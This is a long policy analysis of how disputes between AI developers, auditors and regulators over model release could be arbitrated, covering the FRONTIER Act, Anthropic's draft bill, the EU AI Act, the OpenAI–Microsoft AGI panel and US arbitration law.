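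Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of qualified arbitrators. Suppose 40 people in a country could judge a safety case, and 25 of them have worked for a leading developer or own its shares. Excluding those 25 leaves 15. With twelve disputes a year and three arbitrators for each, every arbitrator would hear two or three cases a year, and a list of seven candidates for one dispute would include almost half the pool. Other connections can also cause bias, such as employment by a group that campaigns for slower AI development. A reasonable compromise would exclude anyone with a current financial interest or a recent job at either party, and allow older ties if the person discloses them. Recruiting safety engineers from aviation, medicine or nuclear power would enlarge the pool, provided they worked with someone who knew AI.

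### Assessors whom the developer pays

Conflicts of interest can also arise before a dispute reaches an arbitrator. Several recent proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that governments license to assess developers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these bodies. An IVO that demanded costly safeguards could lose its customer to a more lenient one.

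An auditor that depends on the developer for next year's contract might accept 4 weeks of restricted release instead of demanding 20. There would then be no dispute to arbitrate, so even a fair arbitration procedure could not correct the outcome.

Whoever pays an assessor also tends to gain influence over what the public learns. Raji and colleagues cite the case of HireVue, a company that sells software for assessing job applicants. HireVue hired a consulting firm to audit it and then controlled how the audit was published, which led to conflicting accounts of what the auditors had found.

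Supporters of private verification reply that the government can punish lax verifiers. Under Ball's plan, certified developers are protected from certain lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. If the government finds a verifier negligent, it can revoke the verifier's license, and every developer that verifier certified loses its protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a verifier with a reputation for leniency. Supporters also argue that private bodies understand the technology better than an agency would and can update their standards faster. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation.

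The threat of revocation would have some effect, but Ball calls it a blunt instrument and intends it for serious misconduct. Revoking a verifier's license would punish developers who had done nothing wrong. If there were only a few verifiers, it could expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate. A verifier that was only slightly too lenient would probably keep its license and its customers.

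AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage. This gives the insurer a much better reason to be accurate, but only up to the policy's limit. If a system could cause $5 billion in harm and the policy covers $500 million, the insurer bears only a tenth of the loss, so it may not be cautious enough about disasters. It may also be too cautious about small risks, because it gains nothing from the good a system does. An insurer should not be the arbitrator, since it has money at stake, but the price it charges to cover an early release would be useful evidence.

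### Random assignment, pooled fees and mixed panels

Assigning arbitrators at random would remove the better-informed party's advantage and stop arbitrators from competing to please whoever chooses them, but it would make awards less predictable. In the earlier table, a random draw could produce someone who prefers 6 weeks or 18, while two well-informed parties would settle on 12. Random assignment is therefore better when one side knows much less than the other, and strike lists are better when both sides know the arbitrators well. Either way, somebody has to choose the roster, and a developer or regulator that controlled that choice would have little need to influence individual appointments.

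Three-person panels would reduce the randomness. If each member prefers a different number of weeks and the panel orders the middle one, the standard deviation falls from 4 weeks to about 2.7. A panel could also combine the skills of a lawyer who runs the hearing, a safety engineer, and a specialist in the danger at issue, such as cyberattacks. It is less attractive to let each party appoint one member and have those two agree on a chair, because if both appointees support the side that chose them, the chair decides alone and the other two only add expense.

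Arbitrators paid by the case have a reason to keep cases coming, as in medical billing disputes, and to please whoever sends them. Egan and colleagues suggest that a flat wage could reduce this bias, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. For AI disputes, all large developers could pay into a common fund, with contributions set in advance, and an independent public body could pay the arbitrators from it. A developer would then pay the same whether it won or lost.

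The small caseload makes this affordable. Twelve disputes a year would need four full-time reviewers if each required as much technical review as DeepMind's safety case. Three arbitrators spending three weeks on each case would add the equivalent of just over two more full-time people. Even at $1 million a year per person, the total would be about $6 million, less than a third of the cost of a week's delay in the previous section's example. Disputes would probably cluster around major releases, so the fund would also have to keep some people on call.

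### Access to confidential evidence

An independent panel is little use if it sees only what the developer chooses to publish. Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields, from finance to nursing homes, gives auditors some way to obtain confidential information. Outside reviewers of AI products have often had no way to obtain it.

According to Brundage and colleagues, auditors may need to interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, its training process, company records and how the company allocates its computing power. They suggest letting a few of the auditors see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Of the four levels of assurance they define, the lowest matches the best current practice, and the highest allows auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. The top two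 levels are not yet feasible, so no arbitrator today could be sure that a developer had disclosed everything important.

The private arbitration provider JAMS has had special rules for AI disputes since 2024. According to JAMS's *AI Innovation Is Accelerating, but Oversight Is Fragmented*, the rules provide for arbitrators who have experience with AI and a default order protecting algorithms and training data. Independent experts can inspect a system in a secure environment and report to the arbitrator, but only if both parties ask for it. That may be acceptable in a contract dispute between two companies, but in a deployment dispute it would let a developer block the inspection most likely to reveal a problem.

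The panel should be able to order an inspection itself. *Experts and arbitration outcomes* (Detotto, Marselli and colleagues, 2024) contrasts Italian public procurement disputes, where the arbitrators decide whether to call a technical expert, with labor disputes, where the parties hire the experts. In the labor disputes, an expert can help one side, but when both sides hire one, costs rise with no measurable effect on the outcome. A neutral expert would spare the developer and the auditor some of that expense. A hearing officer of the kind the FRONTIER Act proposes would also need the power to order an inspection.

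Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence secret, since a leaked description of a flaw could help an attacker. The DeepMind reviewers recommend that a developer at least say that the secret evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. If the developer refuses, the panel should treat the claim that depends on that evidence as unproven.

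The objecting party also needs a way to respond to secret evidence. If the developer shows the panel a test result that the auditor has never seen, nobody may notice that the test left out an obvious attack. The auditor could name one technical representative to examine the material and question the developer's staff. The panel would approve this person and bind them to secrecy. The public version of the award could omit the details of the attack but still state what the developer had to prove, whether it did so, and which evidence remained confidential.

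## How AI laws and proposals would end a deadlock

Even a skilled panel with full access to the evidence needs time to decide. The interim position, meaning what the developer may do with the system until then, can affect the outcome as much as the panel's opinion does.

### How the waiting period changes a settlement

Suppose the case in the running example will take 8 weeks, and both sides expect the arbitrator to order 12 weeks of restricted release, counted from launch. The last column shows the length of restricted release, starting today, that would leave each side as well off as waiting for the award.

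| What the developer may do during the case | What happens if neither side gives way | Likely settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Release the model to everyone | 8 weeks of open access, then the last 4 weeks of restriction | 4 weeks |
| Release it to approved users only | 12 weeks of restriction, 8 of them during the case | 12 weeks |
| Release it to nobody | 8 weeks off the market, then 12 weeks of restriction | 20 weeks |

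The settlement moves from the developer's original offer to the auditor's original demand, even though the arbitrator and the award are the same in every row. These calculations leave out the cost of the hearing. They also assume that the auditor cares only about how many weeks of protection the public gets, and that a week off the market hurts the developer no more than a week of restricted release. It almost certainly hurts more, so a developer kept off the market might accept even more than 20 weeks. If the developer can publish the model's weights during the case, the auditor has nothing left to bargain for.

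In June 2026, Anthropic was in the situation described in the table's last row, and it negotiated instead of suing, as HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts.

The side that gains from waiting can hold out for better terms and has a reason to prolong the case by requesting more tests or contesting every document. A deadline helps only if missing it hurts the party that caused the delay.

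### How much the objecting side must prove

Besides assigning the burden of proof, a procedure has to set how much proof that side needs. Ordinary legal standards can be too demanding when one mistake is much worse than the other. By the earlier comparison of expected losses, holding back a model is worthwhile if:

probability that the model is dangerous > cost of holding it back ÷ harm if a dangerous model gets out

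In the earlier example of a model with a possible hidden ability, waiting cost $200 million. Releasing the weights could cause $5 billion in harm, so withholding them is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 4%. Offering hosted access could cause $500 million in harm, so withholding it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%. The 10% chance in the example therefore justifies withholding the weights but not hosted access. A judge who required proof that the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would allow both kinds of release.

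Putting the burden of proof on the regulator can still be fair if the regulator only has to prove a risk large enough to justify the delay, not that harm will probably occur. The regulator also needs a way to get the evidence, most of which the developer holds.

### The FRONTIER Act's routine reviews

The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LawAI, a legal research group, called an earlier draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for the most advanced AI, but doubted that it would pass soon. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and, as of early September, showed no action since the bill went to two House committees on July 23. The bill does not appear to have reached a vote by early December. If it does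 not become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill's routine reviews cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each must hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). At least every six months, the IVO reports on whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that the benefits of its models outweigh the remaining risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

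| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The IVO sends its report and recommended corrections to the developer and to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Day 14 | The developer tells the IVO what it has done or plans to do |
| Day 21 | The IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough |
| Day 30 | The developer sends the main findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a redacted copy of the original report |

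If new information undermines an earlier report, the IVO has seven days to write a supplement, and the developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary within 21 days.

Suppose the IVO concludes on day 21 that the developer's plan is inadequate, and the developer disagrees. The bill does not assign anyone to decide who is right. The Under Secretary can order another assessment, and the IVO can report violations to federal and state attorneys general. But the fines of up to $1 million a day apply to violations such as not hiring an IVO, denying it access or not filing reports, and not to refusing to make a recommended correction.

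Regulations might fill this gap, because the bill directs the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes this power as narrow, and even a rule that made some corrections compulsory would not necessarily provide a neutral person to settle disputes about them. The bill does provide for a ruling on the lesser question of whether a developer has blacked out too much of a published report. If an official objects, the Under Secretary must decide within 30 days.

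Meanwhile the developer can release the model. Suppose the developer plans 4 weeks of restricted release, and on the first day the IVO recommends 20. The restriction will end on day 28, two days before the developer has to send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary. The IVO has some leverage because the public will see its original recommendations. But the bill does not require the developer to publish the IVO's later opinion on whether the response was adequate.

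The procedure also gives the IVO mixed incentives. It can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This encourages it to recommend too much, and because nobody rules on the recommendation, an IVO that exaggerates does not risk losing a case. But the IVO also depends on the developer's fees, which encourages leniency. Nothing in the bill's section on verification stops a developer from replacing a strict IVO with another licensed one.

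A small amendment would provide a way to end the deadlock. If the IVO still objected on day 21, either side could ask an independent panel to choose the corrections within a fixed number of days. The panel would already have the IVO's report, the developer's reply and the IVO's opinion, so the parties would not need a new investigation.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce a separate power to restrict or suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without waiting for a technical assessment. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too urgent to wait.

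| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to decide, if the request arrived on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

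The developer can thus face 135 days of restrictions before the first renewal. Each renewal can add up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts. Requesting the hearing sooner shortens the process slightly. If the developer requests it on day 1, the Secretary must decide by day 31 and issue any final order by day 38.

The main weakness, as in the Fable 5 dispute, is that the Secretary who issued the order also decides whether it was justified. An official who has shut down a major product has an obvious reason not to admit a mistake. A hearing officer may conduct the hearing, but the Secretary chooses that officer and makes the final decision. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, but also appoints that official.

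The Secretary bears the burden of proof and must show the developer all the information behind the order, but needs only "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for evidence that supports a reasonable belief, a fairly low standard. The Secretary also does not have to weigh the model's benefits, although the IVO must in its routine reviews. A model could therefore pass a routine review because its benefits were large and still qualify for an emergency order.

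A neutral judge can review the dispute only after a final order, when the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days but has no deadline for ruling. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have weighed the evidence differently.

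Except on constitutional grounds, courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one. If the Secretary shuts down a model for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, the developer may never be able to challenge the evidence in court. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days, so a similar episode could end before judicial review became available.

The waiting period would also put pressure on a developer with a good case. Suppose an order takes its model completely offline, and the developer has an even chance of winning the hearing. The model will be offline for 40 days if the developer wins and 135 if it loses, or about 88 days on average. If the model could stay available until the final order, the average would be 45 days. The developer would therefore make concessions worth another 43 days of sales because the order takes effect before the hearing.

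In other respects the bill clearly improves on the June procedure, which gave Anthropic none of the following. The order must explain where the danger comes from and what would end the restriction, including any correction that would make the model safe enough. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days. Final orders are published with redactions so other developers can learn from them.

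The hearing deadline is also unusually effective because missing it hurts the Secretary's own position. The provisional order still lapses on day 45, and the Secretary cannot issue a final order without first deciding the case. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order based on the same facts.

The bill would make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule might not prevent another export-control letter, because an official could cite a different reason. The minor software flaws that Anthropic described in June would probably not have met the bill's threshold, so an official who wanted a restriction would have had even more reason to use another legal ground.

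### Anthropic's draft: a judge must agree first

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, which the company confirmed it was circulating, a judge in Washington would decide whether to block a model (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

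These thresholds are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. The major difference is that, under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before blocking anything. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The draft is therefore more neutral than the FRONTIER Act, whose court review comes later and gives the Secretary more latitude.

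Critics said the draft would make dangerous models too hard to stop. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it tells the judge to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public, but not how leaving the model available could cause harm. The judge needs estimates of both harms to apply the rule for weighing early against late release. The draft's wording therefore favors release, though a sensible judge would presumably consider the danger anyway, since the government has to prove it.

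Critics also worried about the evidence. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report imminent risks within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves as qualified, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, adds that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. The department would then have to prove its case in court with evidence from someone who had a reason not to investigate thoroughly. The FRONTIER Act also puts the burden of proof on the government, but it licenses the evaluators and gives officials the full reports and supporting material on request.

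Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino said the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, but accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". The damage thresholds came from California law, and Cimino thought it was probably time to reconsider them. Cimino compared the process to emergency court orders against dangerous workplaces.

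Mowshowitz rejects the comparison with workplaces because mistakes with advanced AI may be impossible to undo, and says the government should take a model down before arguing about it. Mowshowitz also notes that a workplace-safety official can get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer, which in practice is close to stopping work before the dispute is heard. Under American workplace law, such an order lasts at most five days.

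Whether to withhold the model until the judge decides depends on how long the decision takes and how much harm the model could cause in the meantime. Suppose the decision takes four weeks and withholding the model costs $20 million a week, as in the earlier example. The total cost is $80 million, which is worthwhile if the model has more than a 1.6% chance of causing $5 billion in harm during those weeks. If the developer could detect misuse and limit the harm to $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 16%. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for published weights and models that might escape control, and weaker for a hosted model with good monitoring.

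This calculation leaves out the risk that officials will abuse the power. An official who can shut down a model without a judge can also threaten to do so, and a developer losing $20 million a week may give in even when the evidence is poor. Anthropic has experienced such a shutdown, which makes its concern credible but also gives it a financial interest in limiting the power. A better compromise would let the Secretary stop a model for a few days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge found enough evidence to extend it. If the stop lasted five days, a false alarm would cost about $14 million.

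It is unclear how much of the government's existing power the draft would leave in place. Stanciuc reports that it would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino said it would not replace export controls or other national-security powers. If Cimino is right, the Commerce Department could still have used the procedure it used in June, and the protection of a neutral judge would depend on which law an official chose to cite.

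Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on overriding state laws to make clear that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its models. No revised bill appears to be public. On December 7, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the text as less than a formal bill, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). Amodei had not read it and said the team had gone beyond its intended task.

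*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines broader legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence because they would have access similar to an employee's. But better evidence does not settle who should decide when an evaluator and a developer disagree, or whether the model stays available until that decision is made.

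### The EU AI Act: assessors, the Commission and the courts

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats systems for sensitive uses differently from general-purpose models such as Claude. Some systems for sensitive uses, including certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices, need a certificate from a notified body, an independent assessor approved by a national government. The provider has to prove that its system meets the law's requirements and cannot sell it while waiting for the certificate.

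If the notified body refuses or withdraws a certificate, it must give reasons, and the provider must have access to an appeal procedure. But the Act does not specify who hears the appeal, how long it may take or whether the provider can keep selling in the meantime. An appeal to other staff at the same notified body would be much less neutral than one to an outside panel. In urgent cases, the Act lets a national authority permit the temporary use of a system before its assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as protecting people's lives or public security.

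Under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models need no certificate, so developers can release them without permission. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate these models, require safeguards, and restrict them or withdraw them from the market. It can fine developers who don't comply up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For restricting or withdrawing a model, the Act requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, which is a surprisingly vague standard for the more drastic power.

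Before acting, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This kind of settlement is useful because both sides know exactly what the developer has promised. But the Commission negotiates against the developer and also decides the case if the talks fail, much like the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can have independent experts carry out an evaluation, but their conclusions do not bind it.

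The developer can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court, which is independent of both sides. Suing does not automatically suspend the decision. To obtain a suspension, the developer must show a plausible case and an urgent need to avoid serious and irreparable harm, and the court also weighs the other interests at stake. Lost sales usually do not count as irreparable, because money can make up for them later. A full judgment normally takes more than a year, by which time the model will probably be obsolete. The interim position therefore shifts from favoring the developer to favoring the Commission once the Commission acts.

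The Act also has a procedure in which a third party decides disputes over AI systems, as opposed to general-purpose models. When a national authority finds that a system is dangerous, it can give the provider up to 15 working days to correct the problem, then restrict the system provisionally. If another country's authority objects within three months, the Commission has six months from the original notice to decide whether the restriction was justified. This is the closest the Act comes to arbitration, but it resolves disagreements between governments. A developer that thinks the restriction is wrong cannot start the process itself, and the restriction can remain in force during the dispute.

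CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with the EU law, finds that the most demanding bills failed and that more modest ones, similar to existing industry practice, became law. Binding arbitration of deployment disputes would go well beyond those laws, so it may be easier to begin with contracts or voluntary agreements.

### The expert panel in the OpenAI and Microsoft agreement

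The best-known contract of this kind, between Microsoft and OpenAI, concerned money and access to technology, not permission to release a model. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI in return for a share of its revenue and rights to its technology. Some of these rights depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board could originally decide when that had happened, although OpenAI stood to gain from announcing it.

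In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. The panel was more neutral than OpenAI's board, but delay favored Microsoft, because OpenAI would keep paying it a share of revenue until the panel verified the declaration. In their public announcement, the companies did not explain who would choose the experts, what test they would apply or how long they could take. Those omissions matter because two panels could look at the same AI system and disagree about what counts as "most" valuable work under the definition of AGI.

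The panel lost most of its purpose in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but without exclusivity. There is no public sign that the panel ever made a decision.

OpenAI and Microsoft thus used fixed dates and a fixed limit on payments in place of a question that experts would have struggled to answer. They could do this because their dispute was mainly about how to divide money between themselves. A developer and an auditor could likewise agree in their contract on a schedule that adds weeks for each unresolved flaw, as suggested earlier. An expert panel would still help classify the flaws, especially if the contract specified its members, test and deadline.

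### Keeping the model in restricted release during the case

These procedures differ most in what the developer may do before a decision.

| Procedure | Who decides | Who must prove what | What happens meanwhile | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, routine review | Nobody, if the disagreement continues | No one has a formal burden | The developer can release the model | Reporting ends on day 30, without a ruling |
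| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | The Secretary, then a court | The Secretary must show imminent catastrophic risk | The restriction applies at once | Up to 40 days for the Secretary, no limit for the court |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | The government must show imminent catastrophic risk | The model stays available unless a judge blocks it | Depends on the court |
| EU certificate | A notified body, then an appeal | The provider must show that it meets the requirements | The provider cannot sell a new system | The Act sets no limit for an appeal |
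| EU general-purpose model | The Commission, then a court | The Commission must justify its measure | The model stays available until the Commission restricts it | Often more than a year in court |

In most of these procedures, one side has what it wants while the dispute is pending, so it can gain by waiting. Allowing a restricted release in the meantime would divide the burden of delay more evenly. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders allow this, because the Secretary can limit a model to particular users or require particular safeguards instead of suspending it. But the bill does not require the Secretary to prefer the milder measure, and it provides no similar order for risks that are serious but not imminent.

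In ordinary deployment disputes, restricted release could become the default as soon as a neutral official found an objection serious enough to proceed. Time under restricted release would count toward the award, and the developer could not publish the weights until the case ended. If the parties disputed the approved users or safeguards, the official could set temporary terms. If a model might cause severe harm even in restricted use, the official could suspend it completely, but a judge or independent panel would have to confirm the suspension within days.

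The developer would still lose time if the arbitrator took too long. Suppose that, in the running example, the arbitrator decides 8 weeks after launch that the 4 weeks of restricted release the developer proposed were enough. The developer has then spent 4 weeks longer in restricted release than necessary. But both sides already accept the first 4 weeks, so neither would lose anything by waiting for a decision within that period. The exchange of reports under the FRONTIER Act takes up to 30 days, which could use up all 4 weeks before an arbitrator began.

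## Whether an award can bind a company, a regulator and the public

Suppose the arbitrator decides in time and orders 12 weeks of restricted release, but the developer opens the model to everyone after 7 weeks. Whether anyone can stop the developer depends on where the award gets its legal force.

| Source of force | Whom the award binds | What happens if the loser ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A contract | Only the people and companies that signed it | The winner asks a court to enforce the award |
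| A statute | The parties that the statute names, even if they never agreed | A court or agency enforces the award as the statute directs |
| A license condition | Anyone who wants the license | The agency refuses or cancels the license |

In the United States today, an award in most deployment disputes would be binding only if a contract made it so, because developers normally need no license to release a model and no statute requires arbitration. Congress could create something like a license condition without licensing models. Ball's plan for private oversight would protect certified developers from some lawsuits, and a statute could deny that protection to a developer that refused to arbitrate or ignored an award.

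### What a court checks before enforcing an award

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 covers most American arbitration contracts. Under the U.S. Code's *Award of arbitrators; confirmation; jurisdiction; procedure* (2012), a party has a year to ask a court to confirm an award, and the court must confirm it unless it has one of a few specific defects. Confirmation turns the award into a court judgment, so a developer that ignored it could face penalties for contempt of court.

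A court can cancel an award that a party obtained by fraud, for example by hiding a bad test result. It can also do so if the arbitrator was clearly biased, refused to hear important evidence, or exceeded the powers the parties granted. None of these grounds covers an arbitrator who considers all the evidence honestly and reaches the wrong answer.

The parties cannot add that ground by contract. In *Hall Street Associates, L.L.C. v. Mattel, Inc.* (2008), a landlord and Mattel disputed who should pay to clean up a contaminated site, and had agreed that a judge could correct legal errors and unsupported findings in the award. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the grounds in the Act are exclusive. Caplow (2008), in *Quick is Better than Right*, explains the ruling as a way to preserve the speed of arbitration. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards* notes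 that the Court left open whether judges may also reject an award for "manifest disregard of the law". State law can be more flexible. California's Supreme Court decided later in 2008 that parties using the state's own arbitration law may agree to court review of legal errors.

Courts give arbitrators similar freedom when safety is at stake. In *Eastern Associated Coal Corp. v. Mine Workers* (2000), a coal company wanted to fire a truck driver who had twice tested positive for marijuana. An arbitrator reinstated the driver with conditions, and the Supreme Court upheld the award because no law or regulation forbade the reinstatement. Courts would probably also uphold an award that let a company release a risky AI model too early, since few laws forbid such a release.

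That is too little review for a decision that could injure strangers, but an ordinary appeal would not help much. If the arbitrator orders a 12-week restriction and an appeal takes a year, the court will rule about nine months after the restriction ends. A second panel of arbitrators could check the award much faster. If it finishes during the restriction, the check adds no delay. In the earlier example of a possible $5 billion harm, replacing a 7-week restriction with the 10 weeks that were needed saves $190 million. Even if the check holds the model back for two extra weeks, at a cost of $20 million a week, it is worthwhile as long as it would correct such a mistake more than about one time in five.

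### A contract between a developer and its auditor

A developer and an auditor could agree, before testing begins, that a new model will stay in restricted release until they settle any dispute or an arbitrator decides it. They could use the procedure in JAMS's *Artificial Intelligence Disputes Clause and Rules* (2024), under which JAMS sends the parties the names of at least five potential arbitrators, and each side strikes two and ranks the rest. If the auditor fears an immediate release, it can request emergency relief. JAMS can usually appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours, and the arbitrator then has about two business days to set a schedule for deciding the request.

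The main case is much slower. After a first conference with the arbitrator, the parties have up to 75 days to gather evidence from witnesses. The hearing must start within another 60 days, and the award can take up to 30 days after the hearing closes. That adds up to 165 days, or nearly 24 weeks, not counting the hearing itself. The auditor in the running example is asking for only 20 weeks, so the parties would have to write shorter deadlines into their agreement, which JAMS allows.

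Other parts of the rules suit a deployment dispute. They bar the arbitrator from considering the parties' earlier settlement offers, as in Farber's closed-offer procedure. They also let the arbitrator order a party to do what it promised rather than just pay damages. JAMS's final-offer option is less suitable, because it covers only sums of money and produces awards without written reasons. Parties that wanted to submit rival release plans would need to draft their own version.

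An auditor loses very little itself when a developer releases a model too early. To get an emergency order, a party must show that "immediate loss or damage" will result without one, and the developer could argue that the auditor faces none. For the same reason, the auditor could recover almost nothing in damages afterward. The contract should therefore state that harm to the public counts as loss or damage, and that the arbitrator may order the developer to keep the model restricted.

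Even a well-drafted contract binds only the two companies. The Commerce Department could restrict the model the day after an arbitrator approved its release. If an attacker used the model to harm a hospital, the hospital could still sue the developer, and the award would not prevent a judge from finding that the developer had been careless. The contract cannot take away outsiders' existing rights, though it can give them new ones, such as the right of a named public-interest group to enforce the award.

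### When a government agency agrees to arbitrate

An agency can now bind itself by consent. The Comptroller General maintained for nearly a century that agencies could not let private arbitrators decide claims against the government without explicit permission from Congress, according to *Administrative Dispute Resolution Act*, an account by ACUS, a federal agency that studies government procedure. Congress gave general permission in 1990 but let the head of an agency cancel an award within 30 days, a power it removed in 1996.

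The U.S. Code's *Authorization of arbitration* sets the current conditions for arbitration with a federal agency. Every party must consent, and the written agreement must specify the largest award the arbitrator can make. The parties may choose to submit only some of the issues, or to limit the award to a range. A court can enforce the result against the government. But an agency may not require anyone to accept arbitration in order to get a contract or a benefit. Only Congress could impose such a condition, so the Commerce Department probably could not have required Anthropic to accept arbitration in order to get an export license.

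The Act also tells agencies to consider avoiding arbitration and other informal procedures when a case should set a precedent, raises significant policy questions, calls for consistent decisions, affects outsiders, needs a full public record, or may need a new decision if circumstances change. A major dispute over releasing an AI model could meet all six conditions. The list is only advice, and ACUS stresses that agencies have wide discretion but adds that they should not ordinarily use arbitration to decide a major policy issue.

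Outsiders have some protection here that they lack in private arbitration. A person harmed by the award can ask a federal court to cancel it if the award, or the decision to use arbitration, was clearly inconsistent with the six factors. That could help the operator of a vulnerable computer system, though the word "clearly" makes the test hard to meet.

Voluntary arbitration would fit best where the agency has already made the policy decision. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department could have announced that it would lift the restrictions on Fable 5 once the model's safeguards blocked 99% of attempts to use the Amazon technique. If the two sides disagreed about whether the new classifier met that standard, an arbitrator could have settled that without deciding how much risk the country should accept.

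### Pesticides: arbitration over money inside a safety law

Congress has also built compulsory arbitration into a system for approving dangerous products. A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research on the pesticide's safety. The EPA can use that research to assess another company's similar product later if that company offers to pay for it. Under a 1972 law, the EPA had to set the price when the companies disagreed. Disputes over payment and trade secrets followed, and new registrations nearly stopped.

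In 1978, Congress gave arbitrators the job of setting prices. If two companies had not agreed after 90 days, either could start binding arbitration, and a court could review the award only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. Thirteen large chemical companies sued, arguing that the Constitution reserves judicial power for judges with life tenure, so Congress could not give it to arbitrators with so little court review.

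All nine Supreme Court justices ruled against the companies in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co* (1985), though four did not join the majority opinion. In that opinion, Justice O'Connor rejected the argument about judicial power. She reasoned that the right to payment came from the pesticide law itself and was part of a public program, so Congress had more freedom to choose who would decide disputes about it. Congress could have achieved much the same effect by having the EPA collect fees from later applicants and subsidize the original research. Companies also chose to take part in the program, and the later applicant had expressly agreed to pay what the law required. Courts could still hear constitutional objections.

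The scheme hardly needed courts for enforcement either. The EPA had to deny or cancel the registration of a later applicant that refused to arbitrate or pay, and an original company that refused to take part lost its right to payment. An AI law could similarly make certification depend on compliance with awards.

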